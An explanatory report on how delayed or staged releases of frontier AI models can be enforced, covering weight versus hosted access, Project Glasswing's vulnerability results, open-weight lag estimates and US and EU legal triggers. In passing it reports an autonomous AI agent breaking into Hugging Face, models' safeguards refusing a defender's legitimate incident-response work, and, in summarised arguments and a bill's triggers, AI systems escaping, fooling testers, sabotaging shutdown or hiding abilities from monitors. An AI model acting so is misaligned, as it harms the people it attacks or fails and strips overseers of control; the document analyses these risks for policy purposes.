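# Enforcing a delayed release of frontier AI models from outside the developer

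## Staged release and the parties who can hold one back

A staged release gives a small group of users access to a new AI model first and wider groups access later. Companies mostly do this with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Such a model can help a security team find flaws in its own software and an intruder find the same flaws, and its developer rarely knows everything it can do when training ends. The delay before wider access gives testers time to look for dangerous abilities and defenders time to prepare. It ends with general release, when any customer can use the model.

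A hold is a period during which someone bars or postpones a model's general release. If the developer wants the hold, its success depends mostly on the developer's own discipline and security. A hold is harder to enforce when a third party, such as a government, court, cloud company or outside evaluator, wants it and the developer would rather launch. Whether the third party can enforce it depends on the form in which users receive the model and who runs the systems that deliver it.

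### Weights, hosted access and internal use

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Under hosted access, the weights stay on a provider's servers, and users send requests and receive answers through a chat application or an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests. Under an open-weight release, the developer posts the weights online for anyone to download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the range more finely, into seven levels, from models nobody outside the developer can access to models whose weights, training data and code anyone can use without restriction. For a hold, the most important step is when users first receive a copy of the weights.

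A provider of hosted access runs the model on machines it controls, so it can watch for misuse, close an account, install a fix for all users at once, or switch the model off. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, built a general case for safe deployment on this fact, arguing that a cloud service lets the developer restrict what users do and makes it hard for them to alter the system, and that both protections are much weaker when software runs on a user's own hardware.

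Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run them without the developer. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down their own copies, which Bengio and colleagues count as a significant barrier for casual offenders, but a motivated one can still find a copy elsewhere. The built-in safeguards are also weak. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a small number of harmful training examples is enough to undo a model's safety training. They describe open-weight release as one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. A hold on a hosted model can therefore begin even after launch, but a hold on weights has to be in force before the upload, and one failure can't be undone.

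Some developers have compromised by sending weights only to approved people. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, considered this a real but imperfect barrier, because the developer cannot see whether a recipient passes the file on. Her example of a failed stage is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI offered as a hosted service in 2022, before the planned release of its weights. The weights leaked 12 days later. Weights could also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

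A hold on general release does not stop the developer's own staff and systems from using a model, which is called internal deployment. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite a disclosure by the US developer Anthropic that its staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview during the later stages of the model's development. They are most concerned with models that do privileged work inside a laboratory, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. A model withheld from the public can therefore still help develop its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. California's law SB 53 has since required developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries. These requirements give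 officials information but do not by themselves stop internal use.

### GPT-2 and the changing sense of "staged release"

The term "staged release" came into use in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of internet text. It came in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. In February OpenAI published the weights of the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the rest. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that OpenAI spread the release over nine months because it feared misuse such as fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Larger models wrote more coherently, so OpenAI meant to learn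 from each size before releasing the next.

OpenAI also ran a private stage alongside the public ones, giving four research organisations early access to the larger models under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Cornell University studied how readily people believed the generated text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. In principle, their findings could affect the schedule. In August OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months but reserved the right to change course if a partner's results or actual misuse gave it reason to. Neither did, and by November the company had found minimal evidence of misuse, although its staff conceded that states and sophisticated criminals would be hard to observe.

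GPT-2 is a useful first case because OpenAI could delay its own release but not anyone else's. OpenAI admitted in its original announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that other researchers could reproduce the work. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. A student at the Technical University of Munich planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking with researchers; a group at Brown University published theirs. When OpenAI released the full model, larger language models were already available. OpenAI explained that it had kept to its timetable to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

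*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed giving outsiders a formal role through a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who received early access. One reason was that auditors picked by the developer might fear losing their access if they shared unflattering results. Such a board would have less power than one that could decide whether the next stage begins.

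In 2019 the first users in a staged release got a weaker version of the model. Now they usually get the finished model, and the stages differ in who may use it. Project Glasswing, for example, gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme checks the identity of people who defend computer systems and then lets them use models with fewer restrictions on security work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has described expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) treat this sequencing of access as the central decision about a model that can be used for both attack and defence. They point out that developers'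 published safety frameworks determine whether to deploy a model but not when. In their mathematical model, as in practice so far, the developer chooses how long the early-access period lasts.

People also use "staged release" to mean making a model more open in steps. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed publishing the research papers and general design first, then an API, and the weights last. The Chinese developer Z.ai did something close to this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled settings. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* repeated a remark to Reuters by Gabriel Wagner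 of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

These variants differ in how easily a developer can reverse a stage. Each stage of GPT-2 released another set of weights that could not be recalled, as did the last stage of GLM-5.3. A provider that gives selected customers hosted access can return to the previous stage at any time.

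### From developer to user

Several companies operate between the developer and the user, and each controls access to the model at a different point. Developers of closed models run them in data centres, often rented from a cloud platform, which may also sell access to the model to its own customers. Developers who release a model's weights to the public upload them to a model host, a site that stores files for download. Other firms then download the weights and run the model as a service. A reseller offers many such services through one account and passes each customer's request to one of them.

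The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how quickly control moves along this chain. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, first offered the model as its own hosted service. Three days after the unveiling, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had outrun its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. For new customers, the shortage accidentally worked much like a hold. Meanwhile, Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) page counted down to the publication of the weights on July 27. On that day Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found the 1.56-terabyte file on Hugging Face and the reseller OpenRouter already offering the model from seven providers. Moonshot could no longer have withdrawn the model. Its licence still requires firms that sell access to models and take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months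 to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Moonshot can sue a firm that breaks this term, but it cannot switch off the firm's servers.

| Party | What it can physically stop | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The upload of weights; any use of the model on servers it controls | Copies of weights it has already published |
| Cloud platform | Computing for a developer or provider on its machines; sales through its own catalogue | The same model on another cloud or on private machines |
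| Model host | Downloads from its site | Saved copies and other sites |
| Reseller | Requests that pass through its accounts | Direct access from the developer or another provider |
| User | Its own use, and its own sharing of files or passwords | Everyone else's use |

The developer has the most control over a release, but with open weights it can use that control only before publication. The other companies have partial control. When a host or reseller refuses to serve a model, it diverts users more than it stops them, as long as a competitor is willing to serve them. Cloud platforms are in a somewhat stronger position, because someone with a laptop can do little with a 1.56-terabyte file. For this reason, Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, dates effective access to a model like K3 from when a given user has both the weights and whatever else is needed to run them. Even so,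 seven providers were willing to serve K3 on the first day, which suggests that one platform's refusal would have achieved little.

A government is usually outside this chain and acts on the companies in it through persuasion or law, but only on those within its reach.

### Two conflicts over control

Disputes over a hold take two forms. In one, the developer controls distribution and an outsider wants a delay. The outsider may be an evaluator who has found a dangerous ability, or a foreign government whose banks and hospitals would be exposed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that for most laboratories, an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". It argues that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and that no structure connects them. The outsider therefore has to change what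 the developer wants, or acquire some power over the developer, before the launch date. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, succeeding even a day after launch would achieve very little.

In the other conflict, a distributor or a government controls access and the developer wants to release. A cloud platform may decline to carry a model, or a state may forbid its supply, as the US government did in 2026 when it used export control law to have one developer's models taken offline. The delay takes effect without anyone having to persuade the developer, which must then negotiate, go to court or look for another route to its customers. Enforcing the delay is easier than showing that it was justified and getting the controlling party to end it.

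A developer that depends on a single cloud provider is exposed to that provider's decisions. It can escape by moving to a second provider or, more drastically, by publishing the model's weights. Pressure from a cloud provider can therefore push a developer toward the one form of release that nobody can reverse. How likely this is depends on the developer's business, since a company that makes its money selling hosted access would be giving away its product.

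### Promise, request, order and physical block

Ways of holding back a model differ in how much they depend on the developer's consent. A developer's own promise holds only as long as the developer continues to consent. Z.ai's two-week delay was of this kind. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai released the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but Z.ai staff co-wrote that account, and Z.ai alone decided what counted as complete. A contract makes a promise firmer because the developer consents once and the other party can sue if the developer changes its mind. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar progression in the control of AI laboratories, from publication to contract to law. In their view, an outsider first gains some power to call a halt at the contract stage.

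An outside party can request a delay, but the request works only if the recipient agrees. In 2026 OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models as a limited preview for a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to. In the same announcement, the company objected to such a process as a long-term default. Compliance of this sort is legally voluntary, although a company may well agree because it expects something worse if it refuses. A third party can also send its request to a distributor, such as a model host, which can agree not to list a file without the developer's consent.

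A court, or an agency acting under a statute, can issue an order that binds the recipient whether or not it agrees, and can attach penalties. Staff at the developer, the cloud platform or the host still have to carry out the order by closing the accounts or leaving the file where it is, and a company may delay, appeal or disobey. An order also binds only those whom the issuing state can punish, which is a serious limit when the developer, host and users are in different countries.

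A physical block does not require the developer to agree or obey. A cloud platform can stop a model on its servers by shutting them down. The platform may have no right to do this and may owe damages for breach of contract, but the model is off in the meantime. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, meaning whether anyone can stop a system, from institutional control, meaning whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. For a hosted model, a government can combine the authority of an order with the means to carry out a block by serving the order on the company that runs the servers. Once the weights are public, the same order reaches only the hosts and cloud platforms in its jurisdiction, and private copies keep running.

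## What a delay achieves, and for whom

Delaying a model's general release mainly affects people who have no other way to get a comparable capability. Others might use a rival company's model, open weights, stolen weights, access bought through an intermediary, or a model trained on the delayed model's outputs (distillation). A delay meant to slow attackers can therefore slow defenders more, because a well-funded intelligence agency can try all of these options, while a hospital's two-person security team probably can't try most of them.

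### The same problem in software security

Software companies and security researchers faced a smaller version of this problem long before frontier models. Someone who finds a vulnerability, a flaw attackers could use, can publish it at once or tell the vendor privately and wait. Publishing at once warns users, but it also informs attackers before a patch exists. Waiting gives the vendor time to write the patch, but leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. *Optimal policy for software vulnerability disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) derives the delay that would be best for society as a whole. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry's convention as publishing 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the vendor produces one sooner.

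Commey points out that early access to an AI model has the same structure. The selected defenders correspond to the vendor, and adversaries looking for a substitute correspond to people who might rediscover the flaw.

Delaying an AI model so that defenders can patch is harder than setting a disclosure deadline for a software flaw. A disclosure deadline usually concerns one flaw and one vendor, who knows what to fix. A capable model finds flaws across thousands of programs, many of them maintained by volunteers, and will keep finding new ones after its release. The deadline also gives the vendor a reason to hurry, because the finder will publish after 90 days whether or not the patch is ready. A delayed release puts similar pressure on defenders only if they know when the delay will end.

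### Whom a hold slows

Commey's model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can pursue substitutes while a laboratory withholds its AI model. Defenders can also pursue substitutes, but often with less money and fewer legal options. Opportunistic attackers mostly wait for something cheap and easy to use.

While a model is restricted, the sophisticated adversaries and the defenders each take a random length of time to obtain an adequate substitute. Commey gives both times an exponential distribution, so a group's chance of success in the next month is the same however long it has been trying, and a single rate describes each group. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ per year, they wait 1/λ years on average. If they have several independent routes, the rates add up. Commey's illustrative baseline rates are 0.95 per year for adversaries,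 an average wait of about 1.05 years, and 0.70 per year for defenders, an average wait of about 1.43 years.

Commey's first result is that, if the restriction is permanent, a group that finds substitutes at rate λ can expect λ/(ρ(λ+ρ)) discounted years with the capability, where the discount rate ρ gives later years less weight. This quantity rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. With the baseline rates and Commey's ρ of 0.35, adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years and defenders about 1.90, a modest difference.

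For judging a short hold, a more useful measure is the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years, e^(−λt). This is also the fraction of the model's usefulness that an immediate release would have added by then. At one year the baseline gives 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders, so release would have helped defenders more if the model is equally useful to both. At 30 days the figures are 92% and 94%, so a month's hold keeps the capability from nearly everyone in both groups and slows adversaries almost as much as defenders. The imbalance that worries Commey builds up when restriction lasts for many months. It exists from the first day only if the adversary already has a substitute, in which case a hold of any length keeps tools from defenders without keeping this capability from the adversary.

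Opportunistic attackers complicate the case for release because they have almost no substitutes for the model. Release gives them nearly its full usefulness, and may do so on the same day it helps an excluded defender. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders, and at one year release still helps adversaries slightly more.

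Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of the combinations, early access for defenders followed by open weights in 31.3%, permanent controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in the rest. These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access won 7.7% of the time when Commey narrowed the ranges and 32.3% when he widened them. The more stable finding is that controlled access does best where opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

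### The odds of a useful head start

Early access helps defenders get ahead only if they finish protecting something before adversaries can attack it. In Commey's model, selected defenders receive the AI model at time zero and deploy protection after a random time with rate μ per year, which averages 1/μ years. General release comes after τ years. The head start succeeds if defenders deploy protection before general release and before adversaries obtain a substitute for the AI model.

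The probability follows from a short calculation. The chance that the defenders finish during a tiny interval dt at time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that the adversaries still have no substitute at time t is e^(−λt). Because Commey assumes that the two times are independent, we can multiply these and add up the products for every moment from zero to τ, which gives

μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

The fraction in front is the chance that defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The expression in brackets is the chance that either a defender or an adversary finishes before the hold ends.

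With Commey's λ of 0.95 and defenders who need three months on average (μ = 4), a 30-day hold (about 0.082 years) gives a fraction of 0.81 and a bracket of 0.33, so the head start succeeds about 27% of the time. A six-month hold raises that to about 74%. If the defenders need only one month on average (μ = 12), the 30-day figure is about 61%. The table also includes other hold lengths and a faster adversary who finds a substitute in three months on average (λ = 4).

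| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average time to a substitute | 30 days | 90 days | Six months | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12.6 months | 27% | 57% | 74% | 81% |
| 1 month | 12.6 months | 61% | 89% | 93% | 93% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 24% | 43% | 49% | 50% |
| 1 month | 3 months | 55% | 74% | 75% | 75% |

Adversaries' speed hardly matters in a 30-day hold. Even if they never found a substitute, defenders who need three months would succeed only 28% of the time, because the hold would usually end before they finished. In a six-month hold, adversaries' speed matters a great deal, and faster adversaries cut the same defenders' chance of success from 74% to 49%. A 30-day hold therefore helps most when defenders already know what to do and can finish in a few weeks. Making defenders three times as fast improves their odds about as much as tripling the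 length of the hold, without making anyone else wait longer.

A one-month delay also postpones opportunistic misuse by a month. The formula leaves out this benefit, which is worth having even if no defender finishes anything in that time.

Several of Commey's assumptions probably make the 30-day figures too high. Under a constant rate, defenders are as likely to finish in the first week as in the tenth, but real teams first have to find flaws, write fixes and test them. Commey also leaves out fixes that don't work and leaks from the selected users. Leaks matter more as the programme grows, because each new recipient is another defender but also another possible source of leaks. Commey also excludes events that affect all adversaries at once, such as the publication of a rival's weights. Finally, Commey assumes that the laboratory can commit to its announced date, which is in doubt when a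 developer resists a hold.

In Commey's model, general release means publishing the weights. The developer of a hosted AI model keeps control of the safeguards, so the end of the hold is less abrupt than the formula implies.

### What Project Glasswing found and what got fixed

Commey chose these rates for illustration, but Project Glasswing provides some real ones. Anthropic (2026) launched the project on 7 April 2026 and named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks as participants. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the model had already found serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. Roughly 50 partners had access to the model at first. On 2 June, Anthropic's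 *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an extension to about 150 more organisations.

The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity, with most partners finding hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs of all kinds, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

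Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Patching was much slower there. By the same date Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75. Several maintainers told the company that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks, but that average can only cover bugs that maintainers had already patched.

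By 22 May, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 vulnerabilities of all severities reported in 281 projects, with 97 known to be patched (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it listed 5,087 reported in 680 projects, with 629 patched (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. There was also a backlog of possible flaws that had not reached the maintainers. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, and many that the firms had confirmed had not yet been reported.

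These numbers allow a rough check on μ. In the most favourable case, all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, and maintainers would have fixed 39% of those flaws after more than five months. That corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.1 a year, well below the 4 or 12 in the worked example. At that rate, the chance of a successful head start within 30 days is about 8%.

The estimate is crude because some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, and some of the flaws may not be real, since Anthropic sent most of its reports without an outside check. Open-source volunteers are also probably among the slowest defenders, and Mozilla's experience suggests that a well-staffed company working on its own product can do far better. But much commercial software depends on open-source code, so slow fixes there leave other companies exposed.

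A patch protects nobody until users install it, and publishing one can help attackers in the meantime. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker can learn about the flaws from the fixes, and so doesn't need a model that can find them. Each published fix therefore starts a race between attackers and the rollout of the update, and the deployment time in a defender-first hold should run until users have that update.

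Rivals matched part of what Mythos Preview could do within about four months. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, just ahead of Anthropic's later model, Claude Mythos 5, at 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%, according to eWeek. GLM-5.3 was much weaker at exploiting flaws. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working exploits, it scored 54.4% against 78.0% for Mythos 5, and in a six-hour test on a similar benchmark it completed 130 tasks against 247. By then, withholding Mythos Preview no longer did much to keep others from gaining the ability to find bugs, but the ability to exploit them was still scarcer.

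### How long before open weights catch up

For an attacker who can't steal weights, the most likely substitute is an open-weight model. Estimates of how far these trail the best closed models vary by a factor of two or more. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October study for the research group Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 matched the cyber ability of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December, Raschka (2026) estimated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed by 93 days in general ability, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by 177 days.

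Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index of many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown by one day each day.

Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from what they measure. An open-weight model can be close to the frontier in most subjects but poor at hacking. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored near the leading US models on popular benchmarks, but British government testers found its cyber abilities far behind, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Epoch AI's general estimate is also shorter than its cyber estimate. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026)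 found an average lag of four months since January. The studies also looked at different models on different dates, and an estimate can change by weeks when one strong model comes out.

The measured gap between open and frontier models also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* reports that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, although the private figure may be too high because of faults in how outside companies host open models. In cybersecurity the gap seems to have narrowed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured a gap of four to seven months for two models in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

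Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a developer holds back a model for three months, the lag is measured from a date three months later, so it looks shorter even if open-weight developers have not become any faster.

None of these figures is the λ in Commey's formula. A state may have a quicker private route than waiting for open weights, while a poorly equipped attacker may be unable to run the weights when they arrive. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. According to Mozilla figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the best overall, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. Hosting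 companies remove much of this obstacle by selling access. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers have also begun to use freely available AI. In August, according to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

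*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that open-weight progress had made the question of whether to restrict Mythos moot. That seems too strong for a short hold. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the best closed US models. With a lag of three to seven months, a 30-day hold that starts when a model first reaches a new level of capability would normally end before open-weight models caught up. Uren's argument is stronger against a hold of six months or a year.

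### The case against delaying public release

Early access leaves most defenders out. Even after its expansion, Project Glasswing covered about 200 organisations, and everybody else depended on those organisations or on overworked maintainers to fix the software they used. Anthropic's results suggest that wider access can get more flaws fixed. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses, its business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general release, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to businesses fixing their own code. This suggests that early access should go to those who can change the affected code, even if that means including many small organisations.

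In July, an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a model host. The company's response team tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards refused the requests because they contained real attack code. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, as Commey recounts. Nobody has measured how often safeguards obstruct defenders in this way. Although safeguards rather than a hold caused the problem here, a hold could also leave a victim without a usable frontier model. Commey proposes preparing an emergency route through which identified responders can use a capable model under supervision, which would work in both cases.

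AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in mid-2026, raises another objection, which has less to do with software security. It argues that a hold on public release widens the gap between what a laboratory uses internally and what everyone else can see. The worry is that AI systems could take over, either for themselves or for a small group of people. A model with bad goals could pass them on to a more capable successor that it helps the laboratory build. Officials who examine the successor before its public release may be too late, because a very capable system could look safe in tests, outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release, or escape.

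On this view, internal use is riskier than public use. Delaying public release also gives outsiders less time to understand what is coming, limits the strongest capabilities to fewer people, and withholds tools that could help with safety research. The author thinks that giving access only to selected partners loses most of the benefits of public release, and recommends against delaying it unless development and internal deployment also slow down. The author gives Mythos as an example of an unnecessary delay. Anthropic began using it internally on 24 February, six weeks before the Glasswing partners received it. The author thinks it posed little risk of global catastrophe and should have been released to the public soon after training.

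The Hugging Face incident gives this argument some support. OpenAI traced the break-in mainly to a research model that it used only internally and was testing with reduced safeguards. A hold on general release would not have applied to that model. But it isn't clear that earlier public release would have prevented the break-in either.

Anthropic's reply in the case of Mythos was about near-term misuse. In May it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model and potentially causing severe harm. Releasing it anyway would make attacks on flawed software much cheaper and easier for almost anyone. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) agreed on the day of the launch. AI Futures Notes concedes that delaying release helps limit misuse in the near term,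 but considers delay of unclear value over one to five years and probably harmful after that. The balance may also depend on the type of danger. Defence against biological weapons is probably harder than defence against hacking, but refusing dangerous biology requests hinders defenders less than refusing hacking requests does.

Another argument for delay is that public release speeds up everyone else's AI research. Rivals can use the released model to automate their own work or distil its outputs, which shortens the leading developer's head start. The AI Futures Notes piece calls this plausibly the biggest downside of releasing, though still smaller than the benefits. Commey's formula fixes the adversaries' rate λ in advance. If some substitutes come from distilling a model after its release, a hold lowers λ while it lasts, and the formula understates what the hold achieves. The AI Futures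 Notes piece also allows that delaying public release might be a first step towards delaying internal use, and asks people who support it for that reason to say so.

The objection about the gap is stronger against long or open-ended holds than against a fixed 30-day delay. If every new model waited a month, the public would be a month further behind the laboratories than it is now, but the gap would not grow with each release. A month's delay would matter more if AI research sped up, because the internal models could improve much more in that month than they do today.

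## Which harms justify holding a release

Even a 30-day hold keeps a useful tool from people who would have done good with it, so whoever can impose one needs a rule for when the danger justifies the delay. The finding or event that starts a hold is its trigger. US lawmakers have mostly defined their triggers in terms of catastrophe and have borrowed heavily from one another, so the few words that differ between their texts matter a good deal in determining which harms qualify.

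### The parts of a definition

Most of the US proposals are based on SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

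The incident must also have one of three listed causes. The first is that a model gave expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is that a model, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. The third is that a model evaded the control of its developer or user.

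The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, keeps the same figures but adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. SB 53's definition probably excludes a break-in in which a criminal directs a model step by step, because a human is overseeing the attack. The FRONTIER Act could cover the same break-in if the model helped build the malware and that help was not publicly available.

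The thresholds for the size of a harm are less exact than they look. Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so a model that seriously injures 51 people qualifies, while one that kills 50 does not. Financial harm counts only if it is damage to or loss of property, including intangible property, and the FRONTIER Act excludes falls in share value. Neither text settles whether lost income counts, such as the income a hospital loses when an attack closes it for a week.

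Neither text gives a minimum probability. "Foreseeable and material" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and for a harm as large as a pandemic, nearly every decision would depend on which is meant. The model's own contribution must also be material, which is a matter of judgement. Both texts exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model itself added little.

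SB 53 sets no time limit on catastrophic risk, which makes sense for a law about planning. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". The risk must meet that test, but the injury need not. Suppose tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and that the work would take eight months. The deaths would be months away, but the risk exists as soon as the novice can use the model. Read this way, "imminent" excludes very little. A court that gave the word its ordinary meaning might require the harm itself to be near, and officials could then do little about the threat until late in those eight months.

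### Which texts allow a hold

SB 53 gives nobody the power to postpone a release. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and assess catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

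New York's law is similar. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the 2025 version, and part of its statement of purpose repeats California's almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same 24-hour duty, with the state's financial regulator collecting incident reports and passing them to other agencies as it sees fit.

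The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could limit the order to certain people, purposes or channels of access, or to the period when certain safeguards are missing. Officials could therefore use it to impose a staged release, for example by allowing only hospital security teams to use the model.

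The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a different sort of trigger. The Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage would qualify. So would several events that need not hurt anyone, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, concealing its abilities from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The bill's sponsor, Congressman Lieu, presented it in a statement from his office as a way to stop AI from causing "catastrophic harm", but the phrase does not appear in the bill.

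Those thresholds are much lower, but the bill is poorly suited to delaying a launch. As drafted, it applies to companies that already offer the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it. An alarming test result would not be enough to trigger it, and it might not cover a developer that only publishes weights.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for a danger specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The danger must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses. Developers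 who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice supply much of the detail. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the relevant measure, under which signatories set measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

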